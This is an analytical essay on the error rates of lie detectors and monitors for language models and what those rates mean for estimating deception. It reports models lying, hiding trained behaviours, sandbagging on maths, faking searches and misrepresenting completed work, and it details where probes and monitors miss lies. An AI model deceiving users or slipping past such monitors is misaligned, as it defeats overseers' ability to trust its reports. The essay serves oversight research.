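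For lies, the obvious danger is a new model whose lies are harder to detect. Suppose the old and new models both lie in 2% of their replies, but the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.41 because the new model's reasoning reveals less. The detector will flag 3.56% of the old model's replies and 2.78% of the new model's. These are the same rates as in the earlier comparison, where the new model did lie half as often.

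### When reusing error rates is valid

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic. Their correction tolerates a validation set with a different share of correct answers, provided the chance of each verdict given the true label is the same in both sets. They argue that this is plausible because researchers normally use the same judge with the same prompt on both. If this holds, a developer could label one set of answers in advance and reuse it as new data arrives.

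The mathematics is right, and Fiedler doesn't dispute it. But using the same judge and prompt only guarantees that identical inputs get the same treatment, not that the judge will recognize correct answers from different models equally well. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge recognized them better for some models than for others. A lie detector likewise detects lies only indirectly, through activations, reasoning or text, which may vary with the subject, the model and the reason for lying.

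Lee and colleagues accept that response length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption, and they suggest a partial remedy. Researchers can divide the answers into groups, such as short and long ones, measure the judge's error rates in each, correct each group separately and then combine the results. If group g makes up a share w_g of the target traffic and has a corrected rate π̂_g, the overall estimate is

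π̂ = Σ w_g·π̂_g

This would work for the fiction in the invented example above, because researchers can usually tell that a user asked for a story without knowing whether the reply is a lie. They could use a false positive rate of 11% for those replies and 1% for the others. It wouldn't solve the problem of the two kinds of lie, because nobody can sort the lies in the target traffic by kind before finding them. Researchers have to group replies by something they can see for every reply, honest or not. Each group also needs its own labelled replies, and labelling quickly becomes expensive when a useful estimate already takes thousands of labels.

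### What unlabelled data can reveal

Researchers can detect some changes in the error rates from the replies and detector scores in the target traffic, even without knowing which replies are lies. Flags alone reveal very little, because any flag rate between 1 − Sp′ and Se′ is consistent with the validation error rates. A flag rate of 2.78% could come from a model that lies in 1% of its replies. It could also come from a model that never lies, if the specificity is slightly lower, or from one that lies in 26% of its replies, if the detector catches only 5% of those lies.

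With scores, researchers can run the partial check mentioned earlier by testing whether the target histogram could be a mixture of the two validation histograms. A histogram with k bins has k − 1 independent numbers because the shares add up to 1. Estimating the lie rate uses one, leaving k − 2 to check the fit. Ten bins leave eight, but a simple flag has only two bins, so it leaves none. Researchers can use a standard goodness-of-fit test, preferably one that allows for sampling error in the validation histograms.

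The test only detects changes that don't look like a change in the amount of lying. In the three-score example from the previous section, 8% of honest replies scored 0.9, 20% scored 0.5 and 72% scored 0.1, while 72% of lies scored 0.9, 20% scored 0.5 and 8% scored 0.1. Suppose honest replies score slightly higher in real use, so that the shares become 11.2%, 20% and 68.8%. If 10% of replies are lies, the estimate is 14.5%, yet the fit is perfect. A new kind of lie that gets the same scores as honest replies would be even harder to notice, because it would leave the histogram of honest scores unchanged, however many bins there were.

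Researchers can also compare the conversations, for example by training a classifier to tell validation replies from replies in ordinary use. If the classifier succeeds on replies it hasn't seen, the two sets differ. For lie detectors it will nearly always succeed, because a test built to produce lies rarely looks like ordinary use. A difference alone doesn't show that the error rates have changed, since a detector may work equally well on recipes and tax questions. Failing to find a difference would be more informative, but it wouldn't rule out every problem.

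The hardest case is what *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls concept shift, a change in the relationship between the features and the class. In the version the paper studies, the overall distribution of the features stays the same, so unlabelled data can't reveal the change. This can happen with lies when the detector reads only text. Of the two models mentioned earlier that denied having a hidden goal in identical words, only one was lying, and comparing their denials could not show which. The paper reports that no known quantification method is designed for concept shift, and argues that any solution would need another round of learning, possibly with new labels.

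Dirk Tasche shows, in another paper from the volume edited by del Coz and colleagues, that assuming constant precision instead of constant error rates usually fails too. Under this assumption, researchers would measure what share of flagged and unflagged replies are lies on the validation set, and apply those shares to the target traffic. But those shares can change even if only the mix of replies differs between the settings and the chance of a lie given everything about a reply stays the same. This happens because a flag discards most of what was known about the reply. By Tasche's result, the method is safe for every such change in the mix only if the flag keeps everything about the reply that helps to predict whether it is a lie.

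His example uses a single measurement that follows a bell curve in each class, with 30% of the source data positive. In the target data, the measurements are higher and about 76% are positive. If we replace the measurement with a flag for values above 1, and carry over the shares of positives among flagged and unflagged items from the source data, we get an estimate of about 60%. This problem doesn't arise under prior shift, where lies and honest replies each look the same in both settings, because any summary of them, including a flag, then looks the same too. But according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, that condition is hard to satisfy or verify in practice.

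### Why more data doesn't help

Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but the bias from wrong error rates doesn't. Suppose the detector's specificity is 0.98 on the validation set and 0.975 in real use. If a model lies in 1% of its replies, the corrected estimate will be about 1.63%, however much data the researchers collect. The table gives the typical 95% interval with unlimited conversations, counting only sampling error in the measured specificity.

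| Labelled honest replies | Typical interval | How often it contains the true 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 2.7% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% to 2.0% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1.5% to 1.7% | Almost never |

The interval reflects only how precisely the researchers know the detector's specificity on replies like those in the validation set. Labelling more of these replies can therefore make the interval more misleading when specificity changes between settings. With 1,000 labels, the interval is wide enough to hide most of the problem, but with 100,000 it is very narrow and almost always wrong.

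To include this uncertainty, researchers have to measure the error rates in several settings and estimate how much they vary, as Gelman and Carpenter did for the coronavirus test. The number of settings matters more than the number of labels in each. Ten thousand honest replies from one setting give the false positive rate for only that setting, so they don't show how much the rate might differ in real use. Measuring many settings helps only if real conversations differ from them about as much as the settings differ from each other.

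## How stable are the error rates of lie detectors for language models?

Tests since 2025 have found that the error rates of lie detectors vary a lot with the kind of lie, the model and the conversation. A lie is prompted if the model's instructions ask for it or give the model a role that calls for it. It is trained if researchers fine-tuned the model to lie, for example by hiding something it knows. Otherwise, it is spontaneous. Most lies in ordinary use are presumably spontaneous, but most lies used to validate detectors are prompted, because those are the easiest to collect and label.

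Many of these tests report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a balanced accuracy of 0.85 means a J of 0.70, and 0.50 means a J of zero.

### Trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on lies that models had been prompted or trained to tell. The first was a chain-of-thought monitor. The second, the Apollo probe, follows a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and reads a model's activations while the model answers. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations when the model replies yes or no to a question about whether it has just lied. The fourth detector uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions that follow a reply.

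For the prompted lies, 31 open models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For the trained lies, they fine-tuned two Qwen models to produce 13 models with hidden behaviors. Some of these assume the user is a woman and choose feminine word endings when translating into French, but deny knowing the user's gender if asked. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English.

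The table gives median balanced accuracies, except for the monitor's prompted figure, which is the average for the two original Qwen models. The last column shows the lie rate that the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate if researchers measured J on prompted lies, but 1% of real replies were trained lies and the specificity hadn't changed.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | J | Balanced accuracy, trained | J | Estimate of a true 1% |
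|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.06% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.48% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00% |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70% |

The Apollo probe's threshold flags 1% of ordinary replies. A threshold that flagged 1% of the honest replies in these tests would have reduced the probe's sensitivity from about 71% to 5%.

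The threshold is part of the problem. AUROC, a common measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked most trained lies above most honest answers, but few of those lies scored high enough to be flagged. A lower threshold would catch more, but choosing it well requires labelled examples of such lies.

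Fine-tuning explains only some of the drop. Cooney and colleagues also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, without fine-tuning it. Balanced accuracy was 0.50 for the Apollo probe and 0.51 for the unrelated questions, so both did about as well as chance on this kind of prompted lie. Sensitivity therefore varies even among prompted lies. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning did make lies harder for that probe to detect.

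The monitor's result is probably too favorable. To make sure the models were lying, the researchers discarded transcripts whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so a monitor that reads the reasoning had a good chance of finding the remaining lies.

### Spontaneous lies

The largest gap in error rates between kinds of lie comes from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). In its scenarios, an assistant knows something embarrassing and a user asks a question that touches on it. Llama models wrote both truthful and deceptive replies. Most of the deceptive replies followed an added instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response", but some were written without one.

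A probe separated the prompted deceptive replies from truthful ones almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous deceptive replies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. This difference is hard to see in the overall figures because only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive replies and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 were spontaneous. A detector that caught every prompted lie and 2% of the spontaneous ones would still have an overall sensitivity of 96% on the larger model's replies. If researchers used that 96% to correct the flag rate for a model whose lies were all spontaneous, they would miss nearly all of its lies.

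Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous replies were subtle. They mostly misled by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and several disclosed the embarrassing fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did. In one scenario, a religious leader asks how safe his charity's shipments have been, and both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" reply tell him that explosives passed through the checks undetected. The probe gave the two replies nearly the same score, which may well be right.

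A smaller study had much better results. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with either an instruction to deceive or only an incentive to. A probe trained on the instructed replies had a balanced accuracy of 1.00 on other instructed replies and 0.893 on spontaneous ones, so J fell only from 1.00 to 0.79. This result is for one model, and 0.893 may be a little high because it was the best result from several places to read the activations. A version trained on instructed replies to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty did badly on spontaneous ones, correctly classifying 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

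A J of 0.79 can lead to very different estimates of the lying rate, because balanced accuracy doesn't show which error rate changed. Suppose 1% of replies are lies and researchers assume the detector is still perfect, as it was on instructed lies. If the whole drop in J is due to missed lies, they will estimate that 0.79% of replies are lies. If it is all due to false alarms, they will estimate 22%. Studies of lie detectors would be more useful for estimating lying rates if they always reported sensitivity and specificity separately.

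### False alarms on unfamiliar honest replies

False positive rates can change just as much. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of scenario, with thresholds that caught 90% of deceptive replies. The probes wrongly flagged less than 3% of truthful replies from every model larger than a billion parameters. When they instead trained probes on the MASK benchmark and tested them on the original scenarios, the false positive rate for Qwen models was above 30% at the same sensitivity. J therefore fell from at least 0.87 to less than 0.60. Someone who assumed a false positive rate of 3% when it was 30% would estimate that a completely honest model lies in 31% of its replies.

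The increase was smaller for Llama models, but changing who wrote the replies caused errors, and developers might easily overlook such a change. The original data contained replies written by people or by other companies' models. When the researchers trained a probe on these and applied it to replies that Llama 8B had written itself, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies at the highest sensitivity settings. The scenarios were the same, and the main difference was the style of the text.

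Another example comes from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models and versions of them fine-tuned to lie. In one of its seven datasets, a user with harmful intentions asks whether a model knows the answer to a hazardous question. The model lies by denying that it knows, though it has answered the question correctly elsewhere. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues built a detector for this case. They had Llama 3.3 70B play characters who deny things they know, then compared its activations with those it produced when playing honest characters.

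The detector flagged 88% of the lies and had a J of 0.82, but it was detecting the words "I do not know". It flagged 95% of honest denials, in which the model didn't know the answer, and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge. Because it flagged nearly every denial, true or false, it was little help in telling the two apart. Its overall false positive rate was only about 6% because 135 of the 2,000 honest replies were denials. If denials made up 20% of honest replies in another dataset, the false positive rate would be 19%, and correcting for the original error rates would make a model that never lied appear to lie in 15% of its replies.

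### Thresholds that don't carry over

Researchers often set a detector's threshold to give an acceptable false positive rate on ordinary replies. A standard probe that Al Zami and colleagues tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of 0.94, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies, it caught none of the 139 lies. The lies scored higher than honest replies to similar questions, but lower than the highest-scoring replies to everyday requests. Setting a separate threshold for each dataset, to flag 1% of its honest replies, helped only partly. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.

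Even the sensitivity of one probe on one dataset can depend on a detail of the code. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing dataset at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores each reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should have been the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. With the threshold set correctly, sensitivity fell to 73.2%.

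The probe was unchanged, so the original threshold must have been too low, and its actual false positive rate must have been above 1%. Anyone who used that threshold to estimate a lie rate and assumed a 1% false positive rate would have counted the extra false positives as lies.

Detectors for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on curated harmless prompts may have a very different false positive rate on real chatbot traffic. This warning also applies to lie detectors calibrated on curated sets of ordinary instructions.

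### What the probes respond to

A probe learns whatever separates the lies in its training data from the honest replies, and that difference may have little to do with lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) studied this with 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered factual questions once as a normal assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or an astrologer.

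Most earlier probes seemed to do well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that assigned a character, and every true answer followed the normal prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it, such as "(13)" and "[11]" when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

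| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style, trained on instructed lies | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Apollo-style, trained on role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Trained on the scenarios with embarrassing facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means the probe almost always gave the correct answer a higher lie score than the wrong one. If a probe partly detects broken instructions, its false positive rate will depend on how often honest replies break instructions, which varies with the users and the model. A developer could therefore release a model that follows instructions better and see the flag rate fall, even if the new model lied as often as the old one.

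*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured the effect of new kinds of lie more directly. The researchers trained probes on instructed lies from the four Liars' Bench models and tested them on other parts of the collection. With the most training data and full access to the activations, the average AUROC was 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds. On questions where models deliberately chose wrong answers to avoid helping with harm, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

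AUROC usually limits J but doesn't determine it. If replies with higher scores are always more likely to be lies, J can't exceed 2 × AUROC − 1 at any threshold. J is therefore at most 0.34 when AUROC is 0.67, and at most 0.98 when AUROC is 0.99.

As training data grew beyond about 560 transcripts, probes that read activations kept getting better at detecting instructed lies but became slightly worse at detecting other kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learned details specific to instructed lies from the extra data, perhaps including traces of the instruction itself.

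### Deciding what the model believes

All of these error rates depend on labels, and labelling a reply as a lie means claiming to know what the model believed. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe that, or it may have learned to produce the sentence without any belief about the sky. In either case it isn't lying, but if the researchers label the reply a lie, a detector that correctly doesn't flag it is scored as missing one.

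Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model that was meant to believe its user was a woman assumed the user was a man in 23% of tests. Some of the poor results on trained lies may therefore reflect incorrect labels rather than failures of the detectors. Cooney and colleagues' own models did better in tests outside their training data. Models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% to 78% of cases, depending on which Qwen model they were based on, and models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

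Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a validation set built this way contains only lies that some method can already expose. A detector's sensitivity measured on this set is therefore likely to be higher than its sensitivity to lies in general, and nobody can tell how much higher without labelled examples of the missing lies.

Asking a model about hidden behaviors can produce false confessions, at rates that differ between models. Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training, confessed to hidden behaviors it didn't have in 17.5% to 20% of answers about them, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. A researcher who treated confessions as evidence of hidden beliefs would therefore get many more false labels with Llama.

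A probe's measured error rates depend on whether false statements made in role-play count as lies. von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a normal assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it says that the Earth is flat. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a false statement can do the same harm regardless of why the model makes it. But a model that has fully taken on a character might not believe, at that moment, that the statement is false, and a user who asked for the character may not be misled. If a probe flags these statements, they count toward its sensitivity under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, but they are false alarms if such role-play isn't lying.

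Whether omissions count as deception is also ambiguous. In the scenarios with embarrassing facts, researchers used an LLM judge to decide which replies were deceptive. With its original prompt, the judge labeled 23.5% of Llama 8B's replies as deceptive. A new prompt that paid more attention to omissions raised this to 30.0% for the same replies. A person reviewed 81 disagreements between the two versions, across three variants of the model, and sided with the new prompt in 55 cases and the old one in 24. The new judge may well be better at recognizing deception, but a reply that leaves something out without stating anything false isn't a lie under the definition used here. If a probe didn't flag such replies, its measured sensitivity would understate how well it detects lies.

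### How wrong labels bias the error rates

Labels from LLM judges are reasonably good but far from perfect. In *Scaling Trends*, GPT-4o's labels agreed with people's 86% of the time. Luikham tested a smaller judge, GPT-4.1 Mini, on a sample chosen to include varied levels of deception, and found 85% agreement for fabrications and 82% for omissions.

The effect on a detector's measured error rates is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Suppose a share a of the replies labelled as lies are really honest, and a share b of those labelled honest are really lies. If the detector treats mislabelled replies like any others of their true kind, the share of labelled lies that it flags is (1 − a)·Se + a·(1 − Sp). Rearranging this, and doing the same for the honest labels, gives

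measured sensitivity = Se − a·J

measured specificity = Sp − b·J

Subtracting one from the sum of these gives the measured J, which is (1 − a − b)·J. So wrong labels make the detector look worse than it is on both kinds of reply. If researchers then put the measured rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula, the estimated lie rate in a large sample is

(π − b) / (1 − a − b)

J cancels out, so a better detector would give the same wrong estimate, even if its true error rates were identical in validation and real use. The table shows this for the detector in the running example when 1% of real replies are lies.

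| "Lies" that are honest (a) | "Honest" replies that are lies (b) | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Estimated share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.980 | 1.00% |
| 15% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.980 | 1.18% |
| 34% | 0% | 0.53 | 0.980 | 1.52% |
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.976 | 0.50% |
| 0% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.964 | −1.02% |
| 34% | 13% | 0.53 | 0.879 | −23% |

The estimate is much more sensitive to wrong "honest" labels than to wrong "lie" labels. If a third of the "lie" labels are wrong, the estimate rises by about half, but if even one in 200 "honest" labels is wrong, it falls by half.

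The last row uses real figures. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answer keys behind another Liars' Bench dataset, where models under pressure choose answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions. The checker disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest replies. One likely reason is that about a third of the underlying questions seem to have a wrong or ambiguous answer key, so a model can be marked as lying for choosing a correct answer. The checker also makes mistakes, and disputed labels aren't always wrong. But if they were all wrong, this dataset would be useless for estimating a low lie rate.

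We can also use the formula to check whether wrong labels alone explain why the probe flagged only 9% of the spontaneous replies labeled as lies. If the probe caught 90% of the true lies among them and had a 2% false positive rate, about 92% of those labels would have to be wrong. The labels for subtle omissions may be poor, but probably not that poor, so some of the drop in sensitivity is likely real.

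All this assumes that the labeller and the detector make unrelated mistakes. If they miss the same lies, the detector looks better than it is. Suppose 60% of lies are obvious and 40% are subtle, and a detector catches 90% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones, so its true sensitivity is 56%. If the labeller recognizes only the obvious lies and the researchers leave the doubtful replies out of the validation set, they will measure a sensitivity of 90%. With a specificity of 98%, the corrected lie rate would be about 61% of the true one. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when an LLM judge labels the validation set and a similar judge is the detector.

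### Reasons for optimism

Detecting prompted lies gets easier as models become more capable. Across the 31 models that Cooney and colleagues tested, the balanced accuracy of all four detectors tended to rise with the model's score on a general capability index, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. The Apollo probe's J was 0.28 on the small Qwen3 4B and 0.82 on the much more capable GLM 5.1. *Scaling Trends* also found that false positive rates tended to be lower for larger models when the training and test data were similar.

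That paper's main purpose was to test whether detectors can keep training from rewarding deception. The researchers sent flagged replies to a more reliable labeller and left the rest to one that often preferred lies. With a detector that caught 99% of deceptive replies, 34% of the replies from a trained model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and unflagged, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion. So larger models didn't simply learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

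Better training data also helps. The new probe in the role-play table learned from simple true and false statements, like the older truth probes, but also from examples where an instruction demanded the wrong answer. Its AUROC was at least 0.90 in every role-play test on all three models. The researchers designed the probe with these tests in mind, so it may score worse elsewhere, and they published no error rates at a fixed threshold. Luikham found that a probe trained on spontaneous deception reached a J of 0.96 on instructed deception, higher than a probe trained on instructed deception reached on spontaneous deception, so spontaneous examples may be worth the extra effort to collect.

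There is also some evidence that a model's activations contain information about what it knows beyond the words it writes. Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." A second detector, built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, separated the lies from the honest replies with an AUROC of 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral. It barely beat random directions on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest replies answered different questions, so the detector may have distinguished the questions' subjects rather than whether the model knew the answers.

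Researchers could estimate a lie rate from a large sample even with the Did-You-Lie probe's J of 0.30 on trained lies, if they knew that J would stay at 0.30 and knew the false positive rate. The trend with capability doesn't predict J that reliably. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 had the two highest capability scores among the 31 models, 54 and 51, and told lies under the same prompts. The same probe design, trained separately for each model, had a J of 0.46 on Kimi and 0.78 on GLM. A developer would therefore need to measure the error rates again for every new model, even for the same kind of lie.

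## What have developers reported about deception in real use?

Since August 2025, OpenAI has published figures on how often its models deceive users in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The figures come from real traffic, so interpreting them doesn't require guessing how closely a staged test resembles real use. But they are all flag rates, so estimating the true rates of deception requires the detectors' error rates. OpenAI published almost enough information to do this for the first detector.

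### The GPT-5 monitor

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor for GPT-5 flagged 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. OpenAI's definition of deception covers more than lies. On OpenAI's internal dataset, the monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall.

Recall is the sensitivity, so half of what the correction needs is there. The other half, the false positive rate, follows from the precision if we know what share of the dataset was deceptive. Call that share d. Then

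precision = d·Se / [d·Se + (1 − d)(1 − Sp)]

Solving for the false positive rate, with a precision of 0.81 and a sensitivity of 0.84, gives

1 − Sp = 0.84 × (0.19 / 0.81) × d/(1 − d) ≈ 0.197 × d/(1 − d)

OpenAI didn't publish d, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table puts each implied false positive rate into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

| Deceptive share of the dataset | Implied false positive rate | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, gpt-5-thinking |
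|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.7% | −23% | −27% |
| 20% | 4.9% | −0.2% | −3.6% |
| 9.6% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 2.3% |

The first two rows can't be right. The monitor flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's replies, so it can't have wrongly flagged 4.9% of the honest ones, let alone 19.7%. Either less than about 9.6% of the dataset was deceptive, or the monitor's error rates in real use differ from those on the dataset.

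The second explanation seems more likely. People who build a dataset to test a detector usually include plenty of what it should detect, and they often choose difficult negative examples. Ordinary conversations about recipes and spreadsheets probably cause fewer false alarms. If so, the published precision is almost no help in estimating the false positive rate on ChatGPT traffic, which could be anywhere from zero to 2.1%.

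Even so, if the monitor catches 84% of deceptive replies in real use and has the same error rates for both models, o3 deceived users in 3.3% to 5.7% of its replies and gpt-5-thinking in 0% to 2.5%. The difference between the two rates falls in a much narrower range, 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points. But the 84% figure may not carry over to real use either. If the monitor catches only 40% of deceptive replies there and raises no false alarms, the rates are 12% for o3 and 5.3% for gpt-5-thinking.

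Multiplying each flag rate by 0.81/0.84, to remove the false flags and add the missed cases, assumes that precision is 81% for both models. This simpler method gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking, but precision can't be the same for both if the error rates are the same and one model deceives less. In the 5% row of the table, about 79% of o3's flags are right but only 51% of gpt-5-thinking's.

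OpenAI also didn't publish the dataset's size. If it had 1,000 non-deceptive conversations and 53 deceptive ones (roughly the 5% row), sampling error alone would give gpt-5-thinking a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 2.0%.

Some of what the monitor flagged barely resembles lying. OpenAI sorted the flags into categories and found that gpt-5-thinking was flagged less often than o3 in all but one. In that category, the model decided not to cite sources even though its instructions required citations, and in many of those cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

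### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. These figures also come from chain-of-thought monitors, which OpenAI ran on large samples of conversations from pre-release tests. OpenAI published results from staged tests alongside these figures.

| Setting | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
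| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Questions about missing images, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Questions about missing images, lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The last four rows alone suggest that GPT-5.2 was no more honest than GPT-5.1 and probably less, but OpenAI's explanations for the increases are fairly convincing. Some of the questions about missing images told the model to output only an integer, so it couldn't say that there was no image without breaking that instruction. In some of the coding tasks, the task didn't match the codebase, and GPT-5.2 tried to write the whole codebase from scratch instead of falsely claiming success. Results like these show what a model does in a particular awkward situation. To estimate how often deception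 happens in real use, we would also need to know how often users create such situations.

GPT-5.1's rate of 7.7% is well above those of its predecessor and successor. One likely contributor is "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this was the most frequent misaligned behavior measured in GPT-5.1. Whether it counts as lying depends on what the model tells the user about the supposed search.

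OpenAI gave no error rates for the monitors behind these two figures. The raw flag rate fell by a factor of about five from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. If the monitors' error rates match the 5% row of the earlier table, the corrected rates are 8.0% for GPT-5.1 and 0.7% for GPT-5.2, a twelvefold reduction. If they match the 2% row, the corrected rates are 8.7% and 1.4%, a sixfold reduction. Using the 2% row instead of the 5% row doubles GPT-5.2's rate but barely changes GPT-5.1's, because GPT-5.1's rate is far above any plausible false positive rate.

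### Simulating a deployment

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI now estimates these rates before releasing a model.

The developers start with a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, which is another language model with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehavior, labels the new replies. The share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the developers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

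One advantage of using real conversations is that the model can't easily detect that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For the traditional tests they tried, the rate was at least 98.9%.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Some were forms of deception, and others were disallowed content such as harassment. Three releases gave 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates, which had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5.

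The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the observed rates ranged from below one per 100,000 turns to more than 300. With a range that wide, a method could get a high correlation just by distinguishing common kinds of misbehavior from rare ones. Forecasts that were always ten times too high would still correlate perfectly with the observed rates.

As a harder test, Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's behavior better than assuming it would behave like the older model. The results didn't support this (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis was more favorable to the simulation, partly because a copying error put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows the seven categories closest to deception, in flags per 100,000 turns.

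| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

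In five of the seven, GPT-5.2's rate predicted better than the simulation did. But the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate couldn't. Overall, the simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Developers mostly want warning of large changes, so the method may be more useful than the failed hypothesis suggests.

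The largest error was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the forecast rate. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that any difference from its real behavior had to come from the simulation rather than from users asking different things. The simulation caused most of the large errors, and without the errors it caused, the largest remaining one would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Imitating tools is a more basic difficulty, because a web search today won't return what it returned last month.

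Flag rates in real use change over time, so even a perfect simulation would have trouble predicting them. For a typical category, one model's flag rate varied more from week to week than rates differed between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The observed rates for GPT-5.4 come from only two weeks in March 2026, so they may not describe the model's behavior in June.

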